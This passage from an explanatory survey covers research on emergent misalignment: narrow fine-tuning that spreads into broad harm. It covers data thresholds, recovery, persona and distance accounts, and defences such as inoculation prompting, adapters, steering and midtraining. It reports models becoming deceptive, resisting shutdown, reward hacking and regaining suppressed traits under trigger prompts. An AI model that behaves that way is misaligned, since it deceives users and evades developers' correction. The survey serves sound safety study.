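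On this view, the broad change is the more natural generalisation, and preventing it would require training examples that fit only the narrow change, such as questions about modern technology with modern answers.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for more cases of this kind. They looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-seeming questions and answers that would produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking like someone from the 19th century. The search used a model with 1.7 billion weights and yielded 6,575 datasets. They then trained five other models on each dataset, and 72% of the datasets had their side effect in all five. Machine-learning researchers who read the data were right 63% of the time when picking a behaviour it would cause, compared with 50% for guessing.

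The effects were often modest, and with some datasets they didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. They note that Betley and colleagues saw similar variation. The datasets were built to have side effects, so we can't tell from their number how often side effects arise by accident. Ye and colleagues do cite one accidental case, in which a dataset for teaching business skills, used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was found after release to have made the model less honest.

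A simple version of the persona account fails in an experiment on sports teams. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model on 99 examples to name favourite teams from the American South, and another on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He then asked each model to rate its support for nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

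Both fine-tuned models' answers changed a lot, and in similar ways. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs much more widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9. Both also expressed more support for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one.

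When Terry asked the models to explain their more extreme ratings, the explanations were often contradictory or nonsensical. One model's rating of 1 for gay marriage was followed by "Marriage equality is a basic human right". He suggests that the models may have lost some of their coherence, or may have learned to express opinions, since the original's responses usually include a denial that it has any. The learning rate, 20 times the one Domingues and colleagues used for similar fine-tuning, may have contributed. There is no evidence that sports affected the result, because there was no third model trained on another topic, such as favourite foods.

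### How much bad data does it take?

Real fine-tuning data are rarely all bad, so developers need to know how the share of bad examples affects misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice, but only at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect answers in either subject, when the misalignment score was still zero.

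A small linear model shows how a feature can respond so much earlier than the score. Let the output measure how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1. Represent a coding question as $(1, 1)$, where the first number is a feature that all questions have and the second is specific to coding. A general question is $(1, 0)$. If a share $p$ of the coding examples have harmful answers, and nothing in the questions reveals which, the squared error is lowest when the output on coding questions is $p$. Gradient descent from zero weights gets there with

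$$w = \left(\tfrac{p}{2}, \tfrac{p}{2}\right),$$

so the output on a general question is $p/2$.

The weight on the common feature therefore rises as soon as there is any bad data. But if a grader counts a reply as misaligned only when the output is above 0.3, it will count no replies to general questions as misaligned until $p$ exceeds 60%. If the subject-specific feature is weaker in health questions, say $(1, 0.5)$, the output on general questions becomes $0.8p$, which passes the threshold when $p$ exceeds 37.5%. The gap between health and code could therefore be partly due to differences in how closely the training questions resemble the test questions.

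The OpenAI researchers give two other reasons why code has a weaker effect. They produced the code data by a different method from the advice data, and models trained on code tend to answer general questions with more code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

The variety of the bad data matters as well as its share. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the subjects' separate effects could explain. The linear model behaves similarly. When the harmful answers cover $n$ subjects, each with its own specific feature, the output on a general question is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one subject and 0.8 for four. Every subject strengthens the common feature, just as every length in the varied copying data strengthened the induction head.

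Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) studied the same question on a larger scale in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and law with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct answers, and repeated each run with three seeds. In their conclusion, they warn that even 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. But in their results section, they describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data on both as insignificant, and report noticeable moral misalignment only above 75% incorrect data. In the abstract, they instead write that 10% to 25% incorrect data damages performance but not moral alignment.

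| Study and measure | Share of incorrect data at which an effect appeared |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, toxic persona feature | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, misaligned answers after health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, misaligned answers after code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, conclusion | 10% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, results for finance, health and law | above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, results for code | none on moral alignment |

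The comparison behind the 10% figure is also flawed because Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o, which had no fine-tuning, as their model with 100% correct data. If fine-tuning on entirely correct answers did some damage, they would have attributed it to the first 10% of incorrect answers. Such damage is possible. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned, although fine-tuning on correct answers written by GPT-4o itself had no such effect.

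The high thresholds in the results section may partly reflect how the models produced their answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, so the model always chose its most probable next token. Harmful replies with a probability of 20% would then hardly ever appear, whereas random sampling would produce them about one time in five. This may also be why performance in finance, health and law had mostly recovered with only 25% correct answers, since scattered errors do less harm when a model always picks its most probable output, as with Krestnikov's mathematical problems.

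None of these figures is a safe limit. They depend on the subject, the grader and the sampling method, and the 5% figure suggests that fine-tuning changes a model well before an ordinary test detects it.

### Recovery with good examples

Further training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, all from a single borderline case. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 200 examples are enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

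Adding a health feature to the linear model shows why harmless answers on an unrelated subject can reduce harmful output on general questions. Training only on harmful code leaves the weights for the common, coding and health features at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Training next on harmless answers to coding questions returns the weights to zero. Training instead on harmless answers to health questions, whose input is $(1, 0, 1)$, moves them to $(0.25, 0.5, -0.25)$. The output on general questions then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, below the grader's threshold, but the output on coding questions is still 0.75. The real models showed a similar difference: the one retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

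A developer therefore can't conclude from a clean score on general questions that the bad training has had no lasting effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how lasting the effect is by training a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it.

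But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again, so the immunity had come from the difference in length, not from the recovery. The effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. They write in the abstract that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but in the results they still describe the model as recovering soon after the change. Measuring recovery requires good and bad examples that differ only in quality.

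### Is there really a persona?

Nadaf tested the persona account by intervening on a model's activations during training. He first had the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model read the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as careful. He used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions for each of four subjects. The sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82% of the overlap lay outside the corresponding directions for writing style.

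He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model that had never seen the bad data caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. The structure evidently exists before fine-tuning and can cause the behaviour. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so misalignment may have fallen only because the model had nothing to generalise. The evidence also comes from one author and one model.

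In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar inputs. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and, before fine-tuning, measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

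We would expect such a result from gradient descent on shared features. In a linear model, one step on a training input $x$ changes the output on another input $z$ in proportion to $x \cdot z$, the sum of the products of their features, so training on one input affects the other more when their features overlap more. The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

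They also changed the format of the training data without changing the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into the output of a Python function, and insecure code into a conversation offering coding advice. In every model and dataset they tried, the new format reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average. The reduction for medical advice fits the distance explanation, because most test questions look like requests for advice, not code. The reduction for insecure code doesn't fit as easily, since its new format was closer to the test questions. Rewriting may also have made the flaws less natural or less clearly malicious.

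Earlier researchers had reported that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues found that this held for datasets with a similar format, but often not for others. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse. These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil persona causes all emergent misalignment.

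Li and colleagues also conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, because models instructed to play an evil character gave harmful answers regardless of how far a prompt was from the training data. This is evidence against a complete switch to an evil character. But an instruction at the start of a conversation applies to everything after it, whereas fine-tuning can teach a model to adopt a character more strongly in some contexts than in others. A persona learned this way would also weaken with distance from the training data, so the two explanations are less opposed than they suggest.

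### Training loss, shared representations and forgetting

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn narrow bad behaviour thoroughly and still answer other questions well. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. Some comparisons between datasets may therefore be misleading, since a dataset can look more dangerous just because the model learned it more completely.

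They then trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over a run. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With more than 200 test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100. With 24 questions it reached 19, so a small test can easily give the false impression that training found a safer solution.

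The search covered one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues say all the runs may have reached the same solution. Changing the schedule also can't add the missing examples of good advice on other subjects, which would have favoured the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the general solution was more efficient and stable than the narrow one, which would make gradient descent more likely to find it.

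A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how harmless its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance between questions. The fine-tuned models also varied with the training data, so prior representations can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning moved the activations for test questions in much the same directions as those for training questions. At one of the two layers examined, test questions that overlapped more with the training questions moved more similarly to them, but this relationship was much weaker at the other layer.

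This fits the result on distance. It is also compatible with the persona account, because a persona feature that is active on many questions is a shared representation. The persona account is the stronger claim that the shared part represents a kind of character. Nadaf's and OpenAI's interventions support that claim, but the weak transfer between code and advice is evidence against a single character for all datasets.

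A different explanation is forgetting. A company usually trains a model to be safe before anyone else fine-tunes it, and further training can undo that training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect of insecure code to the erosion of internal structures on which the model's alignment depends.

Forgetting safety training does not seem to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment score was 7%, mostly from a few narrow problems rather than broad misbehaviour. Training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Under reinforcement learning, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so safety training may give some protection there.

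Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, which had no safety training. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model tended to do so after fine-tuning too, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, and the overall scores usually differed. If fine-tuning had only erased the later training, the misaligned models should have resembled the pretrained ones more closely. Forgetting can weaken the effects of safety training, but it doesn't explain why training on wrong answers adds harmful behaviour to a model that never had safety training.

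### What counts as misalignment?

Nearly all these findings rely on a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. When Li and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's, and different judges agreed with one another about as well. Li and colleagues consider this reliable. It may be good enough for averages over many prompts, but it leaves a lot of room for error on individual answers. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different scores, so with a cut-off at 30, the reported rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

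Domingues and colleagues also warn that the usual tests can make lost ability look like misalignment. A model that has become worse at recalling facts will give more false answers without intending to deceive. Their benchmark, EMERGE, therefore measures ability, coherence and refusals separately from eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any that concern the subject of the fine-tuning data, since a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, would be expected to give bad medical advice.

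For each behaviour, EMERGE compares the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ afterwards:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

$\Delta$ is the rise as a share of the largest possible rise. If deceptive answers go from 60% to 77%, $\Delta$ is 0.43, although the rate has risen by only 17 points. Deception started from high rates, between 46% and 70%, so its large values of $\Delta$ correspond to much smaller rises in percentage points.

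Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same questions, and the behaviour of these controls showed almost no shift. Fine-tuning on a subject therefore doesn't cause the harm unless the answers are bad, which is further evidence that forgetting doesn't fully explain it.

Results on the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well (rank correlation 0.84) but predicted poorly which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code had led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers 20% of the time. The same questions gave a rate of 0.00 when averaged over the eight models, but the insecure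 code still produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.57 on average and lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But lost ability can't account for the overall results, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and shifted by only 0.22, and most of the other models shifted without losing much ability.

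The models varied enormously, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest, barely changed, with an average shift of 0.001, but it may not be inherently safer. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and in this model those matrices reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much the results would vary between training runs.

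## Can developers choose which generalisation a model learns?

Data that make a model misbehave may also teach it something useful. For example, coding answers can be carefully documented but contain security flaws, so deleting every flawed answer also removes the documentation. Selective generalisation means learning a wanted trait from data that also show an unwanted one, without the unwanted one spreading. Disambiguating examples help, but developers may have few of them. Several recent methods keep the mixed data and change the conditions under which the model trains on them.

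### Two languages in one dataset

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on English maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. It therefore had a slight preference for Spanish, even though the two languages were equally common in the fine-tuning answers.

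The researchers then repeated the training, but before each Spanish example they placed a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) that read "You always speak in Spanish". They left the French examples unchanged. When they tested the new model without the prompt, it reliably answered in French. When they instead put a French prompt before the French examples, the resulting model answered in Spanish. They call this method inoculation prompting.

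A model with one adjustable number shows how this can happen. Let $b$ be the log-odds of Spanish over French without the prompt, and suppose the prompt adds $s$. If $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds into a probability, the average loss is

$$L(b) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(b+s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-b).$$

At the start, $b = 0$, so the two languages are equally likely without the prompt. If $s = 5$, the prompt already raises the probability of Spanish to 99.3%. The Spanish examples therefore push $b$ up with a strength of only 0.007 (the remaining 0.7%), while the French examples push it down with a strength of 0.5. The loss is lowest at $b = -s/2 = -2.5$, where the probability of Spanish without the prompt is 7.6%. That probability would be 0.7% with $s = 10$, and would stay at 50% with $s = 0$, when the prompt has no effect on the language.

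A prompt that elicits the unwanted trait more strongly should give better protection. Wichers and colleagues found this in experiments, according to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026).

The mixture of languages is a fairly easy test, though, because the French examples directly show the model what to do without a prompt. Even a meaningless label on the Spanish examples might have helped it separate the two halves. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues removed this help by making every answer both Spanish and fully capitalised. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both traits. When every example instead had the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers. When the training prompt was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

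Inoculation didn't always separate the two traits cleanly. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, the result depended on the wording of the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, 75% of answers were in capitalised English if the test prompt included "Be concise", but only 35% if it just described a helpful assistant. After inoculation against capitals, at least 96% of answers were in uncapitalised Spanish with either prompt.

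### What is left for the weights to learn

The proposed mechanism is that the prompt already accounts for the trait, so the weights have less to change. Suppose the original model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the prompt and 90% with it. To make that answer certain, ordinary training must raise its log-probability by $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The prompt supplies 4.5 of this, which leaves 0.1 for the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines the prompt's contribution as

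$$A = \ln\frac{p_{\text{prompt}}(y)}{p_{\text{neutral}}(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{prompt}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{neutral}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the original model gives to an answer $y$ after the instruction and in a neutral context. A request for Spanish contributes nothing to capital letters, so the weights still have to learn those.

A training prompt that makes Spanish more likely can greatly weaken the pressure to learn Spanish as a general tendency, but it never removes that pressure. Suppose Spanish and capitals both start with log-odds of −5, and the prompt adds 10 to the log-odds of Spanish. The first gradient step then changes the model's general tendency towards capitals about 148 times as much as its general tendency towards Spanish. If each tendency has its own weight, the one towards capitals reaches even odds after about 6 units of training time, while the one towards Spanish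 takes about 22,000.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the prompt works through associations the model already has. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on German answers with the Alice prompt. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so the German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. In a similar experiment where Alice spoke in capitals, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

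One of their results is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls, and the fine-tuned model then named owls as its favourite animal more often. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this as effectively as one about loving them, but a prompt about loving birds didn't. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than what the prompt meant.

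### Inoculation against emergent misalignment

The same method works against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause it in GPT-4.1. The first contained insecure code, the second contained examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to get a high score), and the third expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on each dataset with the prompt rarely gave misaligned answers when tested without it.

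The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the training had not simply failed. They also scored no worse on two knowledge tests than models fine-tuned without the prompt. The prompt's wording mattered a good deal. Prompts with the word "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, whereas "You are evil" had much less effect. A prompt that described a coding assistant without mentioning any flaw in the code didn't help.

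This may explain the result of the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code for a security course. The stated purpose accounts for the flaws, much as an inoculation prompt would. Tan and colleagues tested a model trained on those educational examples with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". It occasionally gave misaligned answers, while the original model gave none with that prompt. The educational context may therefore have confined the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

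Tan and colleagues used example answers rather than rewards in all their experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues in production reinforcement learning, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. It also notes that a prompt permitting bad behaviour can lead the model to try more of it during training, a risk specific to reinforcement learning.

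### Traits that return

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait. Models that Tan and colleagues had inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt became misaligned again when told "You are evil". They also gave some misaligned answers when told "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code".

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, completely prevented this when the test had no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Models inoculated with a different prompt gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. Some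 harmless-looking system prompts raised their rate considerably, including one that told the model to adopt the character of a helpful, honest and harmless language model.

The calculation with Spanish and capitals assumed that training doesn't change the prompt's effect. A real network can also learn to connect a trait, wanted or unwanted, with the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of writing in capitals start at −5, and training on examples that all have the Spanish prompt raises them to +5. If the general tendency and the connection with the prompt grow at the same rate, each accounts for half the rise. The model then writes in capitals 99.3% of the time with the prompt, but only half the time without it. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation, and argue that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from testing the model without a cue that was present throughout training.

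*Shifting the Gradient* reports that choosing training prompts from a smaller set gives better protection. Conditionalisation would predict this, because a model can more easily connect a trait with one fixed cue than with many. If conditionalisation is the cause, some of the extra protection depends on users never writing anything the model treats as that cue.

A few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, can reduce the problem. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using six set-ups where 5% of the training examples were clean. They paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up 25% of training. The mixed examples, which showed both traits, kept the inoculation prompt. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with plain inoculation,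 and showed less of the unwanted one under prompts that didn't request it. With a standard assistant prompt, they came close to models trained only on clean examples.

Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain, because plain inoculation with the same repetition did worse. Still, with repetition, 5% clean examples reduced the unwanted trait about as much as 25% or 50% distinct clean examples did without it, so giving clean examples more weight in the average loss could substitute for new ones here. Treating mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait much more common, but treating clean examples as mixed did little harm. A developer should therefore count an example as clean only when fairly sure of it.

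The unwanted trait still appears if someone asks for it. To address this, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the worded training prompt with a trained token, which users can't produce by typing its meaning in English. In its main comparisons, typing the trait's name produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, and at most 8% of the time with the token. With the token, the wanted trait, giving historical background, survived about as well or better in two model families. In a third, OLMo, it appeared in 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% with the worded prompt.

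### Supplying the trait without a prompt

Inoculation prompting needs a model that can show the unwanted trait on request. A safety-trained model may refuse to produce hate speech, and no model can use a cipher it hasn't learned. Riché and colleagues avoid this requirement by supplying the trait through a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They first train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. Then they attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. They discard the first adapter before using the model.

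In one test, the training data consisted of French answers encoded in a cipher, and the goal was to teach the model French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training included no unencoded French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

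Riché and colleagues tested whether the adapter's content mattered by replacing it with random weights of the same overall size. The result was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced the unwanted trait, but it also reduced the wanted one. This may be another case of conditionalisation, with the adapter as the cue.

Preventative steering supplies the trait by changing the model's activations instead. Researchers compare the activations when the model shows the trait with those when it shows the opposite, and take the average difference as a vector $v$. During fine-tuning they add $\alpha v$ to the activations at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and they stop adding it afterwards. Nadaf removed such directions during training, which also stopped his model from learning the bad advice. In the comparison by Riché and colleagues,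 a method of that kind did worse on average than either steering or prompting.

A drift penalty doesn't supply the trait at all. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, departs from the original model, $\pi_0$, on neutral questions, with a strength set by $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Suppose the training data contain dangerous advice in French, and the original model gives safe answers in English. The penalty discourages the model from answering neutral questions in French as well as from giving dangerous advice, because both differ from what the original model does. The penalty does not depend on which of these changes the developer wants.

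Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups with models from five families. The traits they wanted the models to learn, such as speaking French or citing academic sources, were ones that should also appear on unrelated questions. The table ranks the methods by their average results. "Gated" adapters learn how strongly to apply the inoculation adapter to each token, and the version with two gates also adjusts the adapter that learns the task.

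| Method | Wanted trait that survives | Unwanted trait that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | About as much as with ordinary fine-tuning | More than with steering |
| Preventative steering | Less than with prompting | Less than with prompting |
| Inoculation adapter | Less than with steering | Least |
| Adapter with one gate | About as much as with steering | Less than with steering |
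| Adapter with two gates | About as much as with prompting | About as much as with steering |

The drift penalty had the worst overall balance of the four existing methods that Riché and colleagues tested, even though they chose the best of three values of $\lambda$ for each set-up. They point out that the penalty can look better in studies where the wanted trait is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. A method that prevents every kind of generalisation does well in such a test.

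The order of the other methods is uncertain, because results varied a lot between set-ups and the confidence intervals for the averages are wide. Riché and colleagues were testing their own method, but they gave the competing methods some advantages. For the set-ups with emergent misalignment, they reported the best of three versions each of prompting and steering, but used the first adapter they trained.

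Adapters have a clearer advantage in avoiding unexpected triggers. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under prompts that negated the training prompt, copied its sentence structure or used one of its key words in a harmless context. The plain adapter added no such triggers in three set-ups, presumably because the model trained under an ordinary prompt and so had no special cue to associate with the trait. Gated adapters reintroduced some triggers. An automated search for other triggers found none for the plain adapter or the one-gate version, though Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence.

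### Teaching the model a context in advance

Developers could also prepare a model before it sees any mixed data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" context and well everywhere else. A new token with no earlier meaning for the model stood for this context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that contained the token.

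Some versions of the advice were in German, in capitals, in verse or in the style of Shakespeare, so that a harmless trait came with the harmful one. All four styles carried over to tests without the token. German and Shakespearean English carried over about as well as with inoculation prompting, and the other two less well. Misalignment fell by more than half but didn't disappear. It also returned when the test prompt contained ordinary words that suggested a special context:

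| Training and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Special documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Special documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The protection against risky advice disappeared when the prompt contained "quarantine mode", even without the special token. Evidently, a new token doesn't stay separate from ordinary words once the model has been trained on millions of sentences about its meaning.

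Inoculation prompting was simpler than midtraining and left models giving risky advice less often, with about the same amount of broader misalignment. Midtraining did better when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only risky advice. Models midtrained on a broad mix of bad behaviour stayed safe outside the special context in every run, while prompting failed in at least one. Prompting did better when the reward also covered following formatting instructions. The formatting skill largely carried over with both methods, but the midtrained models became more misaligned whenever a test question included similar instructions.

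The method was also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made misalignment worse, and the same recipe didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. Documents in which the token made an AI talk about baking still reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the model understanding the idea of quarantine.

### Which policy does a model learn by default?

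To know whether any of these methods is needed, a developer has to know what the model would have learned without it. Some researchers want to measure directly which policy a language model tends to learn when several would achieve about the same training loss. They call this tendency a generalisation propensity. Measuring it requires a narrow training set that the policies fit equally well and a test of some trait on which they differ. Researchers can then change one thing about the training, such as the pretraining data or the system prompt, and see whether the propensity changes.

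For example, a model could learn to tell the truth or to say whatever its graders believe. If the graders are right about every training question, every example fits both policies. To find out which one the model learned, developers would test it on questions the graders are known to get wrong. They would also need to repeat the training many times, since runs that differ only in their random seed can learn opposite rules. Even if 12 out of 20 runs produced the truthful policy, the 95% confidence interval for its probability would be about 39% to 78%.

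One objection to treating this as a question about inductive bias is that the classical theory works at too low a level. It describes functions by their Fourier frequency, their description length or the size of their weights. There is no obvious way to compare the Fourier frequencies of honesty and pleasing a grader, and the description length of honesty depends on which concepts the model already has. Some researchers who study generalisation propensities avoid the term "inductive bias" for this reason, but they still expect a theory of traits like honesty to agree with the classical theory wherever both apply.

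The objection seems right about Fourier frequency, but it is less convincing against the theory of gradient descent. The argument for inoculation is a calculation about gradients, and it correctly predicts that prompts protect better when they elicit the trait more strongly in the pretrained model, even for traits as abstract as malice. To use it, we only need to measure how strongly a prompt elicits malice, without defining malice in terms of weights. But to predict that "You write secure code" will bring misalignment back, we would also need to know which prompts the model treats as similar.

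A model's activations can provide some of this information. Li and colleagues used activations measured before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would get more harmful answers afterwards. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in inoculated models, prompts that brought a suppressed trait back more strongly also put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had been in during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of one model family. The similarity is measured in the fine-tuned model, so a developer can use it to look for dangerous prompts after training but not to choose the generalisation beforehand.
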